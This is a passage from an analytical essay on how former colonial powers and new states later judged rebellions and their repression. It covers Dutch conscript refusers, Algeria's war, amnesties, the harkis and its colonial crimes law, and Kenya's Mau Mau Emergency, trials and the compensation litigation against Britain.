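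The republic's government in exile responded furiously to Rutte's statement. *Molukkers woedend over uitspraken van Mark Rutte in Tweede Kamer* (RMS-regering in ballingschap, 2023) called recognition of the 1945 date "yet another attack on the right of the RMS to exist". If Indonesia was already an independent republic in 1945, the Moluccan proclamation looks like a breakaway from an existing state. The 1949 date gives more weight to the federation and to what its members expected from it.

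The later date, 1949, helps the Moluccans less than they hope, because the Netherlands handed their islands to the federation that year and they still had to show a right to leave it. But their objection to backdating has some merit, because a former ruler that accepts one people's account of the past may weaken another's claim. A date alone also cannot establish which people had the right to decide, a question that came up again in West Papua.

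### The conscripts who refused to go

Bot's remark that the mistake was visible only from the summit is hard to reconcile with how some Dutchmen acted at the time. The Netherlands sent about 100,000 conscripts to the war. Several thousand men refused to serve in it, many on grounds of conscience or political conviction, according to *Motie van de leden Futselaar en Piri* (2023).

Dutch law recognised a conscientious objection only if the man opposed all violence in all circumstances and could link this directly to his religion. A socialist who thought it wrong to fight Indonesians for wanting the same freedom the Dutch had wanted under German occupation had no legal defence. The authorities exempted some applicants and rejected many others. As Rutte acknowledged in 2022, they prosecuted refusers persistently, secured heavy sentences and hardly ever granted them sentence reductions. Sjoerdsma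 told parliament that refusers often spent years in prison and that some lost the right to vote. By contrast, the major responsible for the Rawagede massacre never faced trial, although his own commander expected a conviction.

Other men refused particular orders once they were in Indonesia. The MP Roelof Bisschop read to parliament from the diary of his father, a conscript in East Java. On 21 June 1949 his father's unit received orders to clear a village and shoot everything and everyone in it. According to the diary, the unit did not fully carry out these orders.

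In 2022 the cabinet offered individual reviews to men who had refused an order and to men who had refused to serve at all. It included the second group because they might already have known about the extreme violence. A man in either group could ask the Netherlands Institute for Military History to examine his case in light of the new findings. If the evidence supported him, "a fitting form of rehabilitation" would follow. The cabinet did not promise to quash convictions, and it warned that few records on those who refused service had survived.

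This narrow basis for rehabilitation favours a man who refused because he had heard about burned villages over one who refused because he thought Indonesia should be free, although Bot and Rutte later came close to endorsing the second man's judgment. When Kati Piri, a Labour MP, asked why the cabinet would not rehabilitate the refusers collectively, the government answered that they had refused for very different reasons. In their motion, Futselaar and Piri said one could conclude retroactively that the refusers' objections had often been legitimate. Despite the word "retroactively", this is the third sense again, since parliament can praise a man in a motion without changing his criminal record.

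In May 2024 the defence minister repeated the offer of individual rehabilitation (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Defensie*, 2024). That October a Christian peace association asked for collective rehabilitation of everyone convicted for refusing, including the dead. In its reply, the ministry again pointed to the individual procedure. Brekelmans forwarded the reply to parliament on 14 November (*Brief van de minister van Defensie*, 2024).

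Some cases would be difficult under any procedure. Jan "Poncke" Princen deserted from the Dutch army in Indonesia and joined the Indonesian side. In the 2023 debate, one MP wanted to restore his honour because he may have stood on the right side of history. Another replied that Princen had lured Dutch conscripts into traps while wearing their uniform, and that refusing to burn a village was a different matter. Accepting Indonesia's cause does not settle their disagreement, which is about what Princen did for that cause.

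The Netherlands has since dropped the requirement that an objection be religious. It has kept the rule that an objector must oppose violence in general, so a conscript who objected only to a colonial war would still fail the test.

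## Algeria: a rebellion recognised by the UN and closed by amnesty

France invaded Algeria in 1830, annexed it in 1848 and divided it into three departments, the units of local government used in mainland France. When the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its armed rising on 1 November 1954, the French government treated it as crime on French soil. The prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, told parliament that month that the Algerian departments were part of the Republic. France's allies had already accepted this description in the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which listed "the Algerian Departments of France" among the territories its members promised to defend. France had never reported on Algeria to the UN as a non-self-governing territory.

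France's claim that Algeria was ordinary French territory looked weaker from inside Algeria, where it governed most people under exceptional rules. Muslims made up about nine-tenths of the population, but most had been French nationals without full citizenship for most of the colonial period. The Algerian Assembly, which France created in 1947, gave Muslims the same number of seats as the European minority. Criminal justice was unequal too. *Du bon usage de la justice pénale pendant la guerre d'Algérie* (Guéry, 1997) traces special courts, exceptional procedures and judicial powers for administrators back to the period before the Second World War, and finds them all again after 1954.

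### Special powers and military courts

In March 1956 the French parliament passed a special-powers law for Algeria. Article 5 gave the government the widest powers to take any exceptional measure that circumstances required to restore order, protect people and property, and safeguard the territory (reprinted in Rudloff's 1982 Senate report, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Lois Constitutionnelles*). For these purposes, the cabinet could change existing legislation by decree. The government used these powers to send nationalists before military courts and to give soldiers police work.

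Fernand Iveton's case shows how harsh the French military courts in Algeria could be. In November 1956 Iveton, a communist of European descent, hid a bomb at the Algiers gasworks where he worked. He had set it to explode after the staff went home, and the police found it before it went off. Ten days later a military court sentenced him to death. President René Coty refused clemency, and Iveton was guillotined on 11 February 1957. By the usual estimates, the courts passed around 1,500 death sentences on supporters of independence during the war, and the authorities carried out about 200.

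Some defence lawyers refused to argue within French law and told the judges that their clients were Algerian fighters whom France had no right to try. French lawyers call this approach a *défense de rupture*. It had little chance of winning an acquittal, because a judge who accepted the argument would have had to deny his own authority. *La justice pendant la guerre d'Algérie, une justice d'exception ?* (2019), a collection of historical studies from ENS Paris-Saclay, includes one on this approach.

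In 1958 the army made a partial concession when General Raoul Salan set up special camps for fighters captured carrying their weapons openly. He ordered that they be treated much like prisoners of war but did not give them that legal status. The executions continued, and that spring the FLN announced that it had shot three captured French soldiers in reprisal. The ordinary law of war would have protected the prisoners whom both sides were killing.

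French soldiers also broke the law that France said it was enforcing. In 1957, during the campaign against the FLN's bombing network in Algiers, paratroopers tortured suspects and killed some of them in custody. Thénault points out in *La bataille contre l'impunité de la torture pendant la Guerre d'indépendance algérienne* that torture went unpunished, partly because of the later amnesty, but remained illegal throughout the war. Even the special-powers law therefore gives the torturers no defence.

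### A rival claim to legality

The FLN took its case to the UN, where France relied on the Charter's rule against intervention in domestic affairs. In September 1955 the General Assembly put Algeria on its agenda by 28 votes to 27. The French delegation walked out and returned only after the Assembly dropped the item in November. The Assembly took up the question again every year. In 1957 it only expressed hope for a peaceful, democratic and just solution. In December 1958 a draft recognising the Algerian people's right to independence won 35 votes to 18, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed.

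The nationalists founded the Provisional Government of the Algerian Republic in Cairo in September 1958, without waiting for the vote. Ferhat Abbas was its president. Arab governments and China recognised it within days, and others followed. This recognition was premature under the test that the League of Nations' jurists had applied to Finland in 1920, because the new government sat abroad and did not control Algiers, where a large French army was still fighting the nationalists' troops.

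In June 1960 the provisional government acceded to the Geneva Conventions. If the accession was valid, captured FLN fighters could claim to be prisoners of war. Switzerland, as depositary, informed the other parties but made clear that it did not recognise the Algerian government, and France rejected the accession. The accession therefore did not help defendants in French courts, but it publicly committed the FLN to rules against killing prisoners and civilians.

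Mohammed Bedjaoui, a legal adviser to the provisional government and later president of the International Court of Justice, made the fullest legal case for Algerian independence in *Law and the Algerian Revolution* in 1961. He argued that Algeria had been a state in 1830 because Algiers had made treaties with European powers, including France, before the invasion. In his view the conquest had interrupted Algeria's exercise of sovereignty but had not destroyed the sovereignty itself. The FLN now had an army, an administration and the support of the population, and a growing number of governments recognised it. Bedjaoui concluded that Algerians were restoring an old state rather than breaking away from France.

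This argument avoids the problem of when self-determination became law, because a state defending itself in 1954 needed no new right. But it faces the same obstacle as India's claim about Goa, because the intertemporal rule requires the conquest to be judged by the law of 1830. Algiers was also formally an Ottoman province in 1830, although it ran its own affairs. Bedjaoui is more persuasive about the 1950s, when the FLN performed some functions of a government in areas that the French could not securely hold.

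### Resolution 1573 and the Évian Accords

On 19 December 1960, five days after Resolution 1514, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1573 by 63 votes to eight, with 27 abstentions. The resolution recognised "the right of the Algerian people to self-determination and independence". It also insisted on respect for Algeria's unity and territorial integrity, which ruled out France keeping the Sahara or a European enclave on the coast. The sponsors had wanted the UN to organise a referendum, but the paragraph proposing one failed.

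Algeria comes closer than Indonesia to the second sense of retroactive legitimation, the declaration of an existing right. The Assembly specifically recognised the Algerian people's right to self-determination while the fighting was still going on. But its resolution set no starting date for that right, did not overturn any convictions, and could not bind France, which refused to take part in the debate.

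President Charles de Gaulle had already offered Algerians self-determination in September 1959, and on 8 January 1961 about three-quarters of those voting in France and Algeria approved a law providing for it. From then on, French law accepted that Algerians could choose independence, but military courts could still punish people for fighting to secure that choice.

France and the FLN signed the Évian Accords on 18 March 1962, and the ceasefire began at noon the next day. According to *Connaître les accords d'Evian* (2018), the text ran to 93 pages and combined a ceasefire agreement with several political declarations. France published it under the title *Algérie : Accord de cessez-le-feu* (Journal officiel de la République française, 1962) and labelled the rest "government declarations". The label allowed France to settle the terms of independence with the FLN without admitting that it had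 made a treaty with a state. Algerians voted almost unanimously for independence on 1 July, and France recognised the new state on 3 July, the date from which Algeria existed as a state in French law.

### What the amnesty decrees did

An amnesty is a law or decree that stops prosecutions for certain acts and cancels convictions for them. It goes further than the remission that freed Nkrumah. France issued two amnesty decrees on 22 March 1962, four days after the accords.

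The first decree covered offences committed in Algeria by people who had joined or helped the insurrection. The Algerian negotiators had insisted on this at Évian. Algerians were about to vote on their future, and it made no sense to keep some of them in prison for demanding what the vote was expected to give them. The second decree covered offences committed during operations against the insurrection, including torture by soldiers and police. The government defended it as simple reciprocity. French human rights campaigners were outraged because the decree ended most of the cases they had brought against torturers.

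Supporters of French Algeria had to wait longer for amnesty. Some generals had attempted a coup in April 1961, and the Secret Army Organisation (OAS) had fought independence with bombings and assassinations. Parliament extended the amnesty to them in stages, usually shortly before or after an election.

| Measure | Main beneficiaries |
|---|---|
| Decrees of March 1962 | FLN members and helpers; soldiers and police who had fought them, all for acts in Algeria |
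| Ordinances of April 1962 | The same groups, for acts in mainland France |
| Law of December 1964 | Many Europeans who had committed crimes in Algeria in response to the insurrection |
| Law of June 1966 | The last French helpers of the FLN; soldiers and police who had tortured OAS members; many OAS members |
| Law of July 1968 | The remaining OAS members and the leaders of the coup |

Because the amnesties came in this order, the FLN's fighters went free in 1962, while some of the French sympathisers who had carried money for them stayed in prison until 1966. Each amnesty also became an argument for the next. A report in the records of the Sénat, the upper house, from the 1965–66 session objected to the exclusion of OAS members convicted of killings. It argued that every camp had committed bloody crimes, and that France had already fully amnestied those of the insurgents and the security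 forces.

The decrees removed the penal consequences of the rebellion but did not make it lawful. If an amnesty meant that an act had been lawful, the second decree would have made torture lawful too, which the French government never claimed. An amnesty also presupposes an offence, since a state has no need to forgive what it never prohibited. Changing the law retroactively, the first sense of retroactive legitimation, would have required a statute declaring that joining the FLN had not been a crime, and the decrees did not address that question.

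French lawmakers distinguished amnesty from rehabilitation in 1982, when they debated pensions for about 2,000 soldiers, police officers and officials who had lost their posts over their political or union activity during the conflicts in North Africa. The National Assembly, the lower house, wanted to exclude the generals because it feared that including them would look like rehabilitation. "Amnesty is not rehabilitation, it is erasure," Rudloff replied for the Senate's law committee, and parliament eventually reinstated the generals on the reserve list. But the committee also refused to rebuild anyone's career in full, because doing so would have implied that the administration had been at fault. In its report, the committee held that the legality of the administration's measures could not be questioned.

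The same bill offered a flat payment to about 700 people whom the authorities had expelled, interned or confined for political reasons in North Africa, but only if they were French. The committee proposed a certificate for Tunisians, Moroccans and Algerians who had suffered such measures or gone to prison for political reasons.

The amnesties still blocked prosecution decades later. In 2001 a retired general, Paul Aussaresses, described in a memoir how he had tortured and killed prisoners in Algiers. In 2003 France's highest criminal court ruled out prosecuting him for these acts, because the 1968 amnesty law covered them and France had not made crimes against humanity a general offence until its new penal code of 1994. A Paris court did fine him for justifying war crimes in his book.

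### Killings of civilians

The amnesty also covered FLN members who had killed civilians. In August 1955 the FLN led attacks around Philippeville, now Skikda, that killed over a hundred people, many of them European civilians. French troops and settlers killed far more Muslims in reprisal. In September 1956 Zohra Drif left a bomb in the Milk Bar, a crowded café in Algiers, killing and maiming customers. A court sentenced her to 20 years. The amnesty freed her in 1962, five years after the death of Iveton, who had tried to avoid hurting anyone. She later sat in Algeria's upper house.

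Defenders of the FLN argue that a just cause legitimates the whole struggle, including acts that look terrible in isolation. They have some strong points. Officials had rigged elections against nationalists, so peaceful politics offered little hope. France also killed far more people. French historians put the war's dead at about 500,000, including 400,000 Algerians, while Algeria puts the total at 1.5 million, according to Justice Info's *Algeria passes law declares French colonisation a crime*. Larbi Ben M'hidi, an FLN leader whom the French captured in 1957, reportedly told journalists that he would gladly exchange his side's bombs in baskets for French aircraft.

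That answer explains why a weaker army uses bombs, but not why it leaves them in cafés. Nor does it explain the killings around Melouza in May 1957, when FLN fighters killed around 300 men they suspected of supporting a rival Algerian movement. The victims belonged to the people whose self-determination the FLN said it was defending. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions banned such killings whatever the cause, and the provisional government accepted the Conventions in 1960.

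Resolution 1573 supports the cause the FLN fought for but does not address these methods. A person can hold that Algerians were entitled to independence and that the Milk Bar bombing was murder. The amnesty makes this harder to see because it set the same terms for freeing men who had attacked army posts and men who had killed villagers.

### The harkis

More than 200,000 Algerian Muslims served France as auxiliary soldiers during the war. People call them harkis, after the *harkas*, the units in which many served. Some joined out of loyalty and many for the pay. Others wanted protection from the FLN or revenge for relatives it had killed, and the army pressed some into service. All were serving the recognised government under the law in force.

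The Évian declarations promised that nobody would face prosecution or discrimination for acts committed before the ceasefire. The FLN did not keep this promise to the harkis. After the ceasefire the French army disarmed most of them, and ministers in Paris ordered officers not to bring them to France outside the official scheme. Some officers disobeyed and saved the families of their men. In the following months, FLN fighters and mobs tortured and killed harkis across the country. Estimates of the dead range from about 10,000 to over 100,000, and nobody has established a reliable figure. Tens of thousands of harkis and relatives reached France, where the state housed many of them in fenced camps, some of them open until the 1970s.

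Bedjaoui's theory makes the harkis' position worse. Treason is a crime against a state to which one owes allegiance. If the Algerian state had survived since 1830, as Bedjaoui argued, a harki in 1958 owed it allegiance and was betraying it. If Algeria became a state only in 1962, he was not legally a traitor. He also had no practical way of knowing which theory would prevail, since only French courts could openly try him. The ban on retroactive punishment exists to protect people in this position.

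French governments took decades to admit their part. In 2016 President François Hollande acknowledged the state's responsibility for abandoning the harkis, for the massacres of those left behind and for the inhuman conditions in the camps. His successor, Emmanuel Macron, asked their forgiveness in 2021. A law of February 2022 recognised the nation's responsibility for the conditions in the camps and offered compensation to former residents. In 2018 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had likewise held the state liable for the camps. It refused to rule on the most lethal part of France's conduct, the failure to protect the harkis in Algeria, on the grounds that this was a matter of France's relations with another country.

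### French acknowledgements

For 37 years after the fighting ended, the official term for the Algerian war in French law was "operations carried out in North Africa". In October 1999 parliament replaced it with "the Algerian war" in the legislation on veterans and war victims. This corrected the record but had few legal consequences, since the amnesty had long since ended the criminal cases. It did not retroactively give FLN prisoners prisoner-of-war status or quash Iveton's conviction.

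The later acknowledgements concern individual killings. Paratroopers arrested Maurice Audin, a 25-year-old mathematician and communist, in Algiers in June 1957, and the army claimed that he had escaped. In April 1962 the amnesty ended the investigation into his disappearance. In September 2018 Macron acknowledged that soldiers had tortured Audin and that he had died under torture or been executed. He also blamed the system of arrest and detention that the special powers had made possible. In March 2021 he acknowledged that the army had tortured and murdered Ali Boumendjel, a nationalist lawyer whose death it had presented as suicide. On 1 November 2024, the seventieth anniversary of the rising, he acknowledged that French soldiers had killed Ben M'hidi, whose death had also been presented as suicide.

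The killings were already illegal at the time, as at Rawagede, so none of these statements applied modern law to the past. The French state had lied about the killings, and no French soldier can now be tried for them. *"French Algeria", a Near Perfect Crime*, a critical study of French presidential texts on colonial crimes, argues that the demand for reconciliation has blocked any chance of justice. This is a fair criticism of the amnesty, which the presidents did not create but have shown little interest in removing.

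French politicians are still arguing over which deaths deserve official recognition. Left-wing and Green members of the National Assembly have proposed a resolution on the police killings of Algerian demonstrators in Paris on 17 October 1961, according to L'Expression's *La vérité mémorielle s'invite à l'Assemblée française*. The ordinances of April 1962 had barred prosecution for those killings. Tadjer (2026) reports in *Mémoire France-Algérie : l'extrême droite ouvre un nouveau front* that the far right wants recognition of the massacre of Europeans in Oran in July 1962.

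### Algeria's law on colonial crimes

On 24 December 2025 Algeria's lower house passed a bill declaring French colonisation a crime. Millennium Post's *Algeria votes to declare French colonisation a crime* (2025) reports that 340 of the house's 407 members voted for the bill, which France called a "hostile act". The version the house passed demanded an official apology and described full compensation for all the damage of colonisation as an inalienable right of the Algerian state and people.

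The upper house rejected 13 articles of the bill on 22 January 2026, and a joint committee began work on a compromise in February, according to Ennahar's *اللجنة المتساوية الأعضاء تبدأ أشغالها لاقتراح قانون تجريم الاستعمار الفرنسي* (2026). President Abdelmadjid Tebboune had said in 2024 that he wanted France to recognise its crimes and was not asking for money. On 9 March the lower house approved a text without the demands for an apology and general reparations. The text kept a demand for compensation for victims of French nuclear tests, according to Justice Info's *Algeria parliament approves amended law criminalising French rule*. The resulting law, Law 26-10, is dated 12 May 2026.

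The law covers the period from the French landing on 14 June 1830 to 5 July 1962. madjidserrah reproduces its 21 articles from the official gazette in *النص الكامل لقانون تجريم الاستعمار الفرنسي للجزائر*. The list of colonial crimes begins with aggression against the Algerian state, which fits Bedjaoui's view that such a state existed in 1830. It also includes torture, killings outside the law, special courts and the theft of the state treasury. Article 5 removes any time limit for these crimes, and Article 7 assigns legal responsibility to France.

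Independent Algeria came closest to changing the law retroactively when its legislature declared 132 years of French rule criminal, including decades when international law allowed conquest. The law does not bind France, as Hosni Kitouni, a historian of colonialism, told Justice Info, although he thought it politically important. Some of the acts it lists, such as torture in 1957, count as crimes without a retroactive law. To call the invasion itself a crime, Algeria can rely only on its own declaration and the disputed argument that the conquest never gave France valid title to the territory.

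The law has more force inside Algeria. Article 6 classifies every form of harki cooperation with the colonial authorities against the independence struggle as treason. The December text had used "high treason", but the joint committee softened it to reduce the legal weight of the charge, according to *Algérie-France : ce que contient la nouvelle loi sur la criminalisation*. The law sets no penalty for the treason itself, but it punishes promoting colonialism through media, academic, cultural or political activity with five to ten years in prison. Under Article 17, anyone who praises the harkis or justifies their cooperation faces two to five years. A harki's grandson in Algiers could go to prison for arguing publicly that his grandfather had only obeyed the law of the time.

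## Kenya: power transferred while the fighters stayed outlawed

In Algeria, the movement that had fought France took over the state. In Kenya, Britain had largely defeated the rebels by the end of 1956, and seven years later it handed power to politicians, most of whom had not fought. The new government kept the rebels' movement illegal for almost forty years.

Most of the rebels were Kikuyu, a people of the central highlands, where white settlers had taken much of the best land. They demanded land and freedom and bound their members by secret oaths. The British called the movement Mau Mau and banned it in 1950.

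### The Emergency

The governor, Sir Evelyn Baring, declared a state of emergency on 20 October 1952, six days after the British cabinet authorised it. McCombe (2011), in *Mutua & Ors v The Foreign & Commonwealth Office*, a High Court judgment on claims by former detainees, traces the legal basis to a 1939 order supported by Acts of the British Parliament. The order let the governor declare an emergency and issue regulations with wide powers of arrest and detention, so detention without trial was lawful in the colony.

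The camps held an estimated 150,000 people, according to DW's *Colonial abuse costs Britain* (2013). In one Nairobi operation that began in April 1954, the security forces detained 16,500 people. The historian Caroline Elkins told the High Court that by the end of 1955 the authorities had also moved more than a million Kikuyu from their homesteads into 804 guarded villages behind barbed wire.

The regulations also extended the death penalty to carrying a gun or ammunition, administering a Mau Mau oath and keeping company with armed rebels. By the usual count, the colony hanged 1,090 people for Mau Mau offences, more than five times as many as France executed in Algeria. Many of the 1,090 had been tried for offences other than murder. In his 2013 *Statement to Parliament on settlement of Mau Mau claims*, Foreign Secretary William Hague acknowledged the "unprecedented use of capital punishment".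 He added that many detainees were never tried and that many were never proved to have links with Mau Mau.

Estimates of the number of Kenyans killed in the repression range from 10,000 to 90,000, according to Africanews' *Kenya : enterrement d'un vétéran oublié de la résistance Mau-Mau* (2026).

### Kenyatta's trial at Kapenguria

Police arrested Jomo Kenyatta on the night the Emergency began. He led the Kenya African Union, a legal party, and had denounced Mau Mau at a public meeting that August. The government nevertheless charged him and five others with managing Mau Mau, and tried them at Kapenguria, a remote town in the north-west.

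The evidence against Kenyatta was poor. The main witness, Rawson Macharia, testified that Kenyatta had administered an oath to him in March 1950, months before the ban. In 1958 Macharia swore that his testimony had been false and that the government had rewarded him with a course of study in England. A court then jailed him for swearing a false affidavit. The magistrate at Kapenguria, Ransley Thacker, had come out of retirement for the case and received £20,000 from the government. In April 1953 he sentenced Kenyatta to seven years' hard labour.

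Gandhi had admitted everything the prosecution needed, so even a fair court would have had to convict him. Kenyatta denied the offence and may well have been innocent. An appeal court could have cleared him under the colony's own law, without relying on any theory of self-determination, but his appeals failed.

### The execution of Dedan Kimathi

Dedan Kimathi commanded fighters in the forests of the Aberdare mountains. In October 1956 a policeman shot and captured him. The prosecution charged him with possessing a revolver and ammunition, and the regulations did not require it to prove that he had killed anyone. Kenya's chief justice sentenced him to death, and the prison authorities hanged him on 18 February 1957, a week after France guillotined Fernand Iveton.

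Kimathi would have struggled to claim combatant status even under the 1977 Protocol, because it would have been hard to show that his forces enforced the laws of war among themselves.

### Mau Mau's victims and the loyalists

Mau Mau killed more than 2,000 people by Hague's count, which includes 200 casualties among the British regiments and police. About 32 were European settlers, and most of the others were Africans. On the night of 26 March 1953, attackers at Lari burned families in their huts and hacked people to death as they tried to escape. They killed around 70 people, many of them women and children, in households connected to a chief and his supporters. Government forces then took revenge on suspected rebels in the area and probably killed at least as many.

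Kikuyu who sided with the government are known as loyalists. Many served in the Home Guard, an armed village militia. Some were Christians who refused the oath, some had land or office to protect, and others had lost relatives to Mau Mau. Former detainees later accused Home Guards, among others, of torture.

In January 1955 Baring offered two amnesties at once. Rebels who surrendered would escape the death penalty but still be detained, and loyalists would not face prosecution for earlier abuses. France issued a similar pair of amnesties for rebels and its own forces in 1962, but its decrees also freed the rebels.

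The loyalists did far better after independence than the harkis did in Algeria. The colonial government had rewarded them with land, jobs and trading licences, and in the 1957 elections it let Kikuyu vote only if they could show they were loyal. Many kept their property and posts under the new government, whereas in Algeria the harkis' enemies had taken over the state.

### Independence through elections

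Britain began transferring power to elected African politicians after its military victory. Africans elected members to the colony's legislature for the first time in 1957, and conferences at Lancaster House in London negotiated new constitutions between 1960 and 1963. As late as 1960, the governor called Kenyatta a leader to "darkness and death". But the Kenya African National Union won the most votes in the 1961 election and refused to form a government while Kenyatta remained in detention. The governor released him that August. Kenyatta's party won again in May 1963, and he became prime minister.

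Kwame Nkrumah had also gone from prison to government because he had the support of voters Britain could not ignore. Britain did not have to accept in either case that the earlier conviction was wrong.

Historians disagree about how much the rebellion hastened independence. It showed that the settlers could not hold the colony without British troops and money. The killing of 11 detainees at Hola camp in March 1959 also embarrassed the government in Parliament. But Britain was also leaving colonies that had no comparable revolt. The rebellion failed militarily but probably weakened the settlers' claim to rule Kenya.

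Kenya became independent on 12 December 1963. The Kenya Independence Act, as McCombe quotes it, provides that from that day the British government "shall have no responsibility for the government of Kenya". The Act did not address events before that date. Resolution 1514 was by then three years old, and Kenya's people had a good claim to independence under it, whether or not the fighters in the forests had broken the law.

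### Banned by the state they had fought for

The order that gave Kenya its constitution also kept the colony's existing laws in force. The new government could have repealed the measures against Mau Mau, but Kenyatta wanted settlers and investors to stay, relied on former loyalists in the administration, and feared veterans who expected free land. In 1962 he called Mau Mau a disease that Kenya had eradicated and should never remember. Around independence he offered an amnesty to fighters still in the forests, and his security forces later pursued some who stayed there.

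In a second judgment in *Mutua & Ors v FCO*, McCombe (2012) records that independent Kenya's own legislation banned Mau Mau organisation until 2002 or 2003. Anyone who organised or took part in the movement's activities faced up to 14 years in prison. Former detainees told the court that they could not safely discuss what had happened to them in the camps.

President Mwai Kibaki's government lifted the ban in 2003. In February 2007, fifty years after Kimathi's execution, Kibaki unveiled a statue of him in central Nairobi. The 2010 constitution turned Kenyatta Day, which marked the anniversary of the 1952 arrests, into Heroes' Day.

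These steps belong to the third sense of retroactive legitimation. Lifting the ban made it legal to organise from then on, and the statue honoured Kimathi without overturning his conviction. Kenya's parliament could have declared that possessing a weapon for the rebellion was never a crime. Kenya has also treated the veterans unevenly. Africanews reports that Christopher Njora Muronyo, a Mau Mau general, was buried in February 2026 without official honours and without having recovered his land. Kimathi's burial place remains unknown, according to TRT World's *Kenya’s Mau Mau seeks $2.2 trillion for Britain's colonial atrocities*.

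### Mutua: who owed the debt?

In 2009 five elderly Kenyans sued the British Foreign Office over their treatment in detention. The abuse included castration, rape and severe beatings. One of them, Wambugu Nyingi, had been at Hola, where guards left him for dead among the 11 corpses until a doctor noticed he was alive.

They sued for assault, battery and negligence, which were already civil wrongs in the 1950s. The British government accepted that, if their accounts were true, they would have had good claims at the time against the men who hurt them, and most probably against the colonial administration. But it denied that it was liable itself and asked the court to strike out the case.

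The British government relied on a constitutional doctrine that the Crown is legally divisible. Under this doctrine, the Queen's government in Kenya was legally separate from her government in London, even when London sent the instructions. On this view, only the colonial government was liable, and its liabilities passed to independent Kenya in December 1963.

The claimants answered with foreign examples. France's highest administrative court had held that Algeria inherited most obligations from the colonial period, but not those arising from measures aimed specifically at suppressing the insurrection. This is clearly fair, since a new state should not have to pay for the violence its former ruler used to prevent its independence.

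McCombe rejected the argument in July 2011. He thought the French cases depended on the Évian agreements, and he found no practice uniform enough for a rule of customary law. The colony's ordinary debts and road accident claims also had to pass to someone, and he held that they had passed "seamlessly" to the new government. Kenya was free to exclude such claims by legislation. His solution is tidy, but under it a man tortured for opposing the colonial government could claim only against the state that replaced it.

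The judge let the rest of the case continue because the British government might be liable for its own conduct. A directive of June 1953 had given a British general, Sir George Erskine, full command of the security forces. In 1957 the Colonial Secretary had approved a technique called dilution, in which officers isolated small groups of detainees and used force to make them cooperate. The judge also thought it arguable that failing to intervene could become a policy of letting the abuse continue. English courts refuse to admit evidence obtained by torture, and he suggested that it might be "dishonourable" for them to refuse a claim that the government had negligently failed to prevent torture.

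In January 2011, after a historian asked about papers missing from Kenya, officials found about 300 boxes of them at a government property in Buckinghamshire.

### The ruling on time limits

The next obstacle was the time limit. English law gave the claimants three years to sue, and their deadlines had passed between 1960 and 1963. A judge may disregard the limit if it is fair to do so, and the most important consideration is whether the defendant can still get a fair trial.

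At the hearing in July 2012 the government admitted that the colonial administration had tortured the three remaining claimants who gave evidence. It also accepted that their delay until 2003 was excusable or at least understandable, partly because of Kenya's own ban. But it argued that most of the ministers and officials who could have explained the surviving documents were dead.

That October, McCombe found that a fair trial was still possible and allowed the three claims to proceed. He gave slight weight to the two governments' efforts at the time to limit inquiries into the camps. In August 1959, for example, the Colonial Secretary had telegraphed that ministers wanted a report on the camps to appear during President Eisenhower's visit, so that it would receive "no undue publicity". He refused to extend the time limit for Susan Ngondi, who had died without signing a witness statement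 and whose mistreatment the government had not admitted.

International law played almost no part in this decision. McCombe accepted that international law prohibits torture absolutely, but found no rule in it that overrides domestic time limits for civil claims. He held that a fair trial is as necessary in a torture case as in one about a traffic accident.

Nobody asked the court to rule that the rebellion had been lawful or that Kenyans had a right to independence in 1952. The claimants cited Article 73 of the UN Charter, but for its promise to protect colonial peoples against abuses. They also argued that Britain owed them a duty because they had been "Her Majesty's subjects, owing allegiance to the Crown", so a loyalist whom the police tortured by mistake could have brought the same claim. It was strange for people detained as suspected rebels against the Crown to rely on their allegiance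 to it, but the widows of Rawagede had also benefited from being their ruler's subjects.

### The settlement of 2013

The government appealed but settled before the Court of Appeal ruled. On 6 June 2013 Hague told the Commons that Britain would pay £19.9 million, including legal costs, for 5,228 claimants. The claimants' share was £13.9 million, according to a Telegraph report summarised in History News Network's *Mau Mau uprising*. Divided equally, that would be about £2,660 each. Britain also agreed to support a memorial in Nairobi to victims of torture.

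Hague said Britain recognised that Kenyans had suffered torture and other ill treatment "at the hands of the colonial administration". He said the government "sincerely regrets that these abuses took place" and that they "marred Kenya's progress towards ...". He did not apologise, continued to deny that British taxpayers were liable, and said the settlement set no precedent for other former colonies.

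The wording condemns officials' torture of detainees but does not say that anyone was right to rebel. The phrase about progress even suggests that Kenya was already moving towards independence and that the abuses hindered it, although in 1952 Britain had no plan to leave soon.

Gitu wa Kahengeri, a leader of the Mau Mau War Veterans' Association, called the settlement the "beginning of reconciliation", according to the BBC's *Mau Mau torture victims to receive compensation*. The BBC's correspondent described the reaction in Kenya as muted, possibly because Britain still denied liability.

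### The failure of the Kimathi group action

More than 40,000 other Kenyans had filed a separate action in March 2013, alleging abuses throughout the Emergency. The case was named after its lead claimant, Kimathi. UK Human Rights Blog's *Kenyan “Mau Mau” claim dismissed* (2018), by a barrister who had acted for the government, explains why the first test case failed.

The claimant, whom the court called TC34, said that officials had tortured him, detained him without conviction and forced him to work. His claim was about 56 years late, and he gave no reason for the delay in his evidence. His lawyers pointed out that claimants were poor, often illiterate and former members of a banned organisation, but the judge, Mr Justice Stewart, wanted evidence that these circumstances had delayed TC34 himself. An extensive search found no documents on his detention. The government could not identify the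 alleged attackers, and many potential witnesses were dead. After a 223-day hearing, Stewart concluded in August 2018 that "there cannot now be a fair trial of any of the core allegations".

The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in October, as 1COR's *Guy Mansfield QC upholds Kenya Emergency Group Litigation judgment* (2018) reports. In November Stewart dismissed a second test claim, and the remaining test claims failed with it, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Kenyan Emergency Group Litigation claims dismissed* (2018).

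The most important difference from Mutua was that the government did not admit the torture here. It had done so in Mutua, just as the Dutch state had admitted the facts of Rawagede. Relying so heavily on an admission gives a government a reason to admit as little as possible, and it favours victims whose suffering officials happened to record.

Stewart's decision is still legally defensible. He had earlier found that the gap in the records was not due to the government irresponsibly destroying documents, and a court cannot award damages on the basis that abuse was common and a claimant was probably among its victims. A compensation scheme could pay claimants on that basis because it can set a lower standard of proof. Britain did not create one, although it could have done so without a court order.

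### Words of regret since then

At a state banquet in Nairobi on 31 October 2023, King Charles expressed sorrow and deep regret for past wrongs and said there was no excuse for the abhorrent violence against Kenyans during their struggle for independence. He spoke on behalf of the British state but made no formal apology. He went a little further than Hague, who had described Kenyans as progressing towards independence, by describing them as fighting for it. He thereby re-evaluated the cause as well as the abuses, but this changed no one's legal position.

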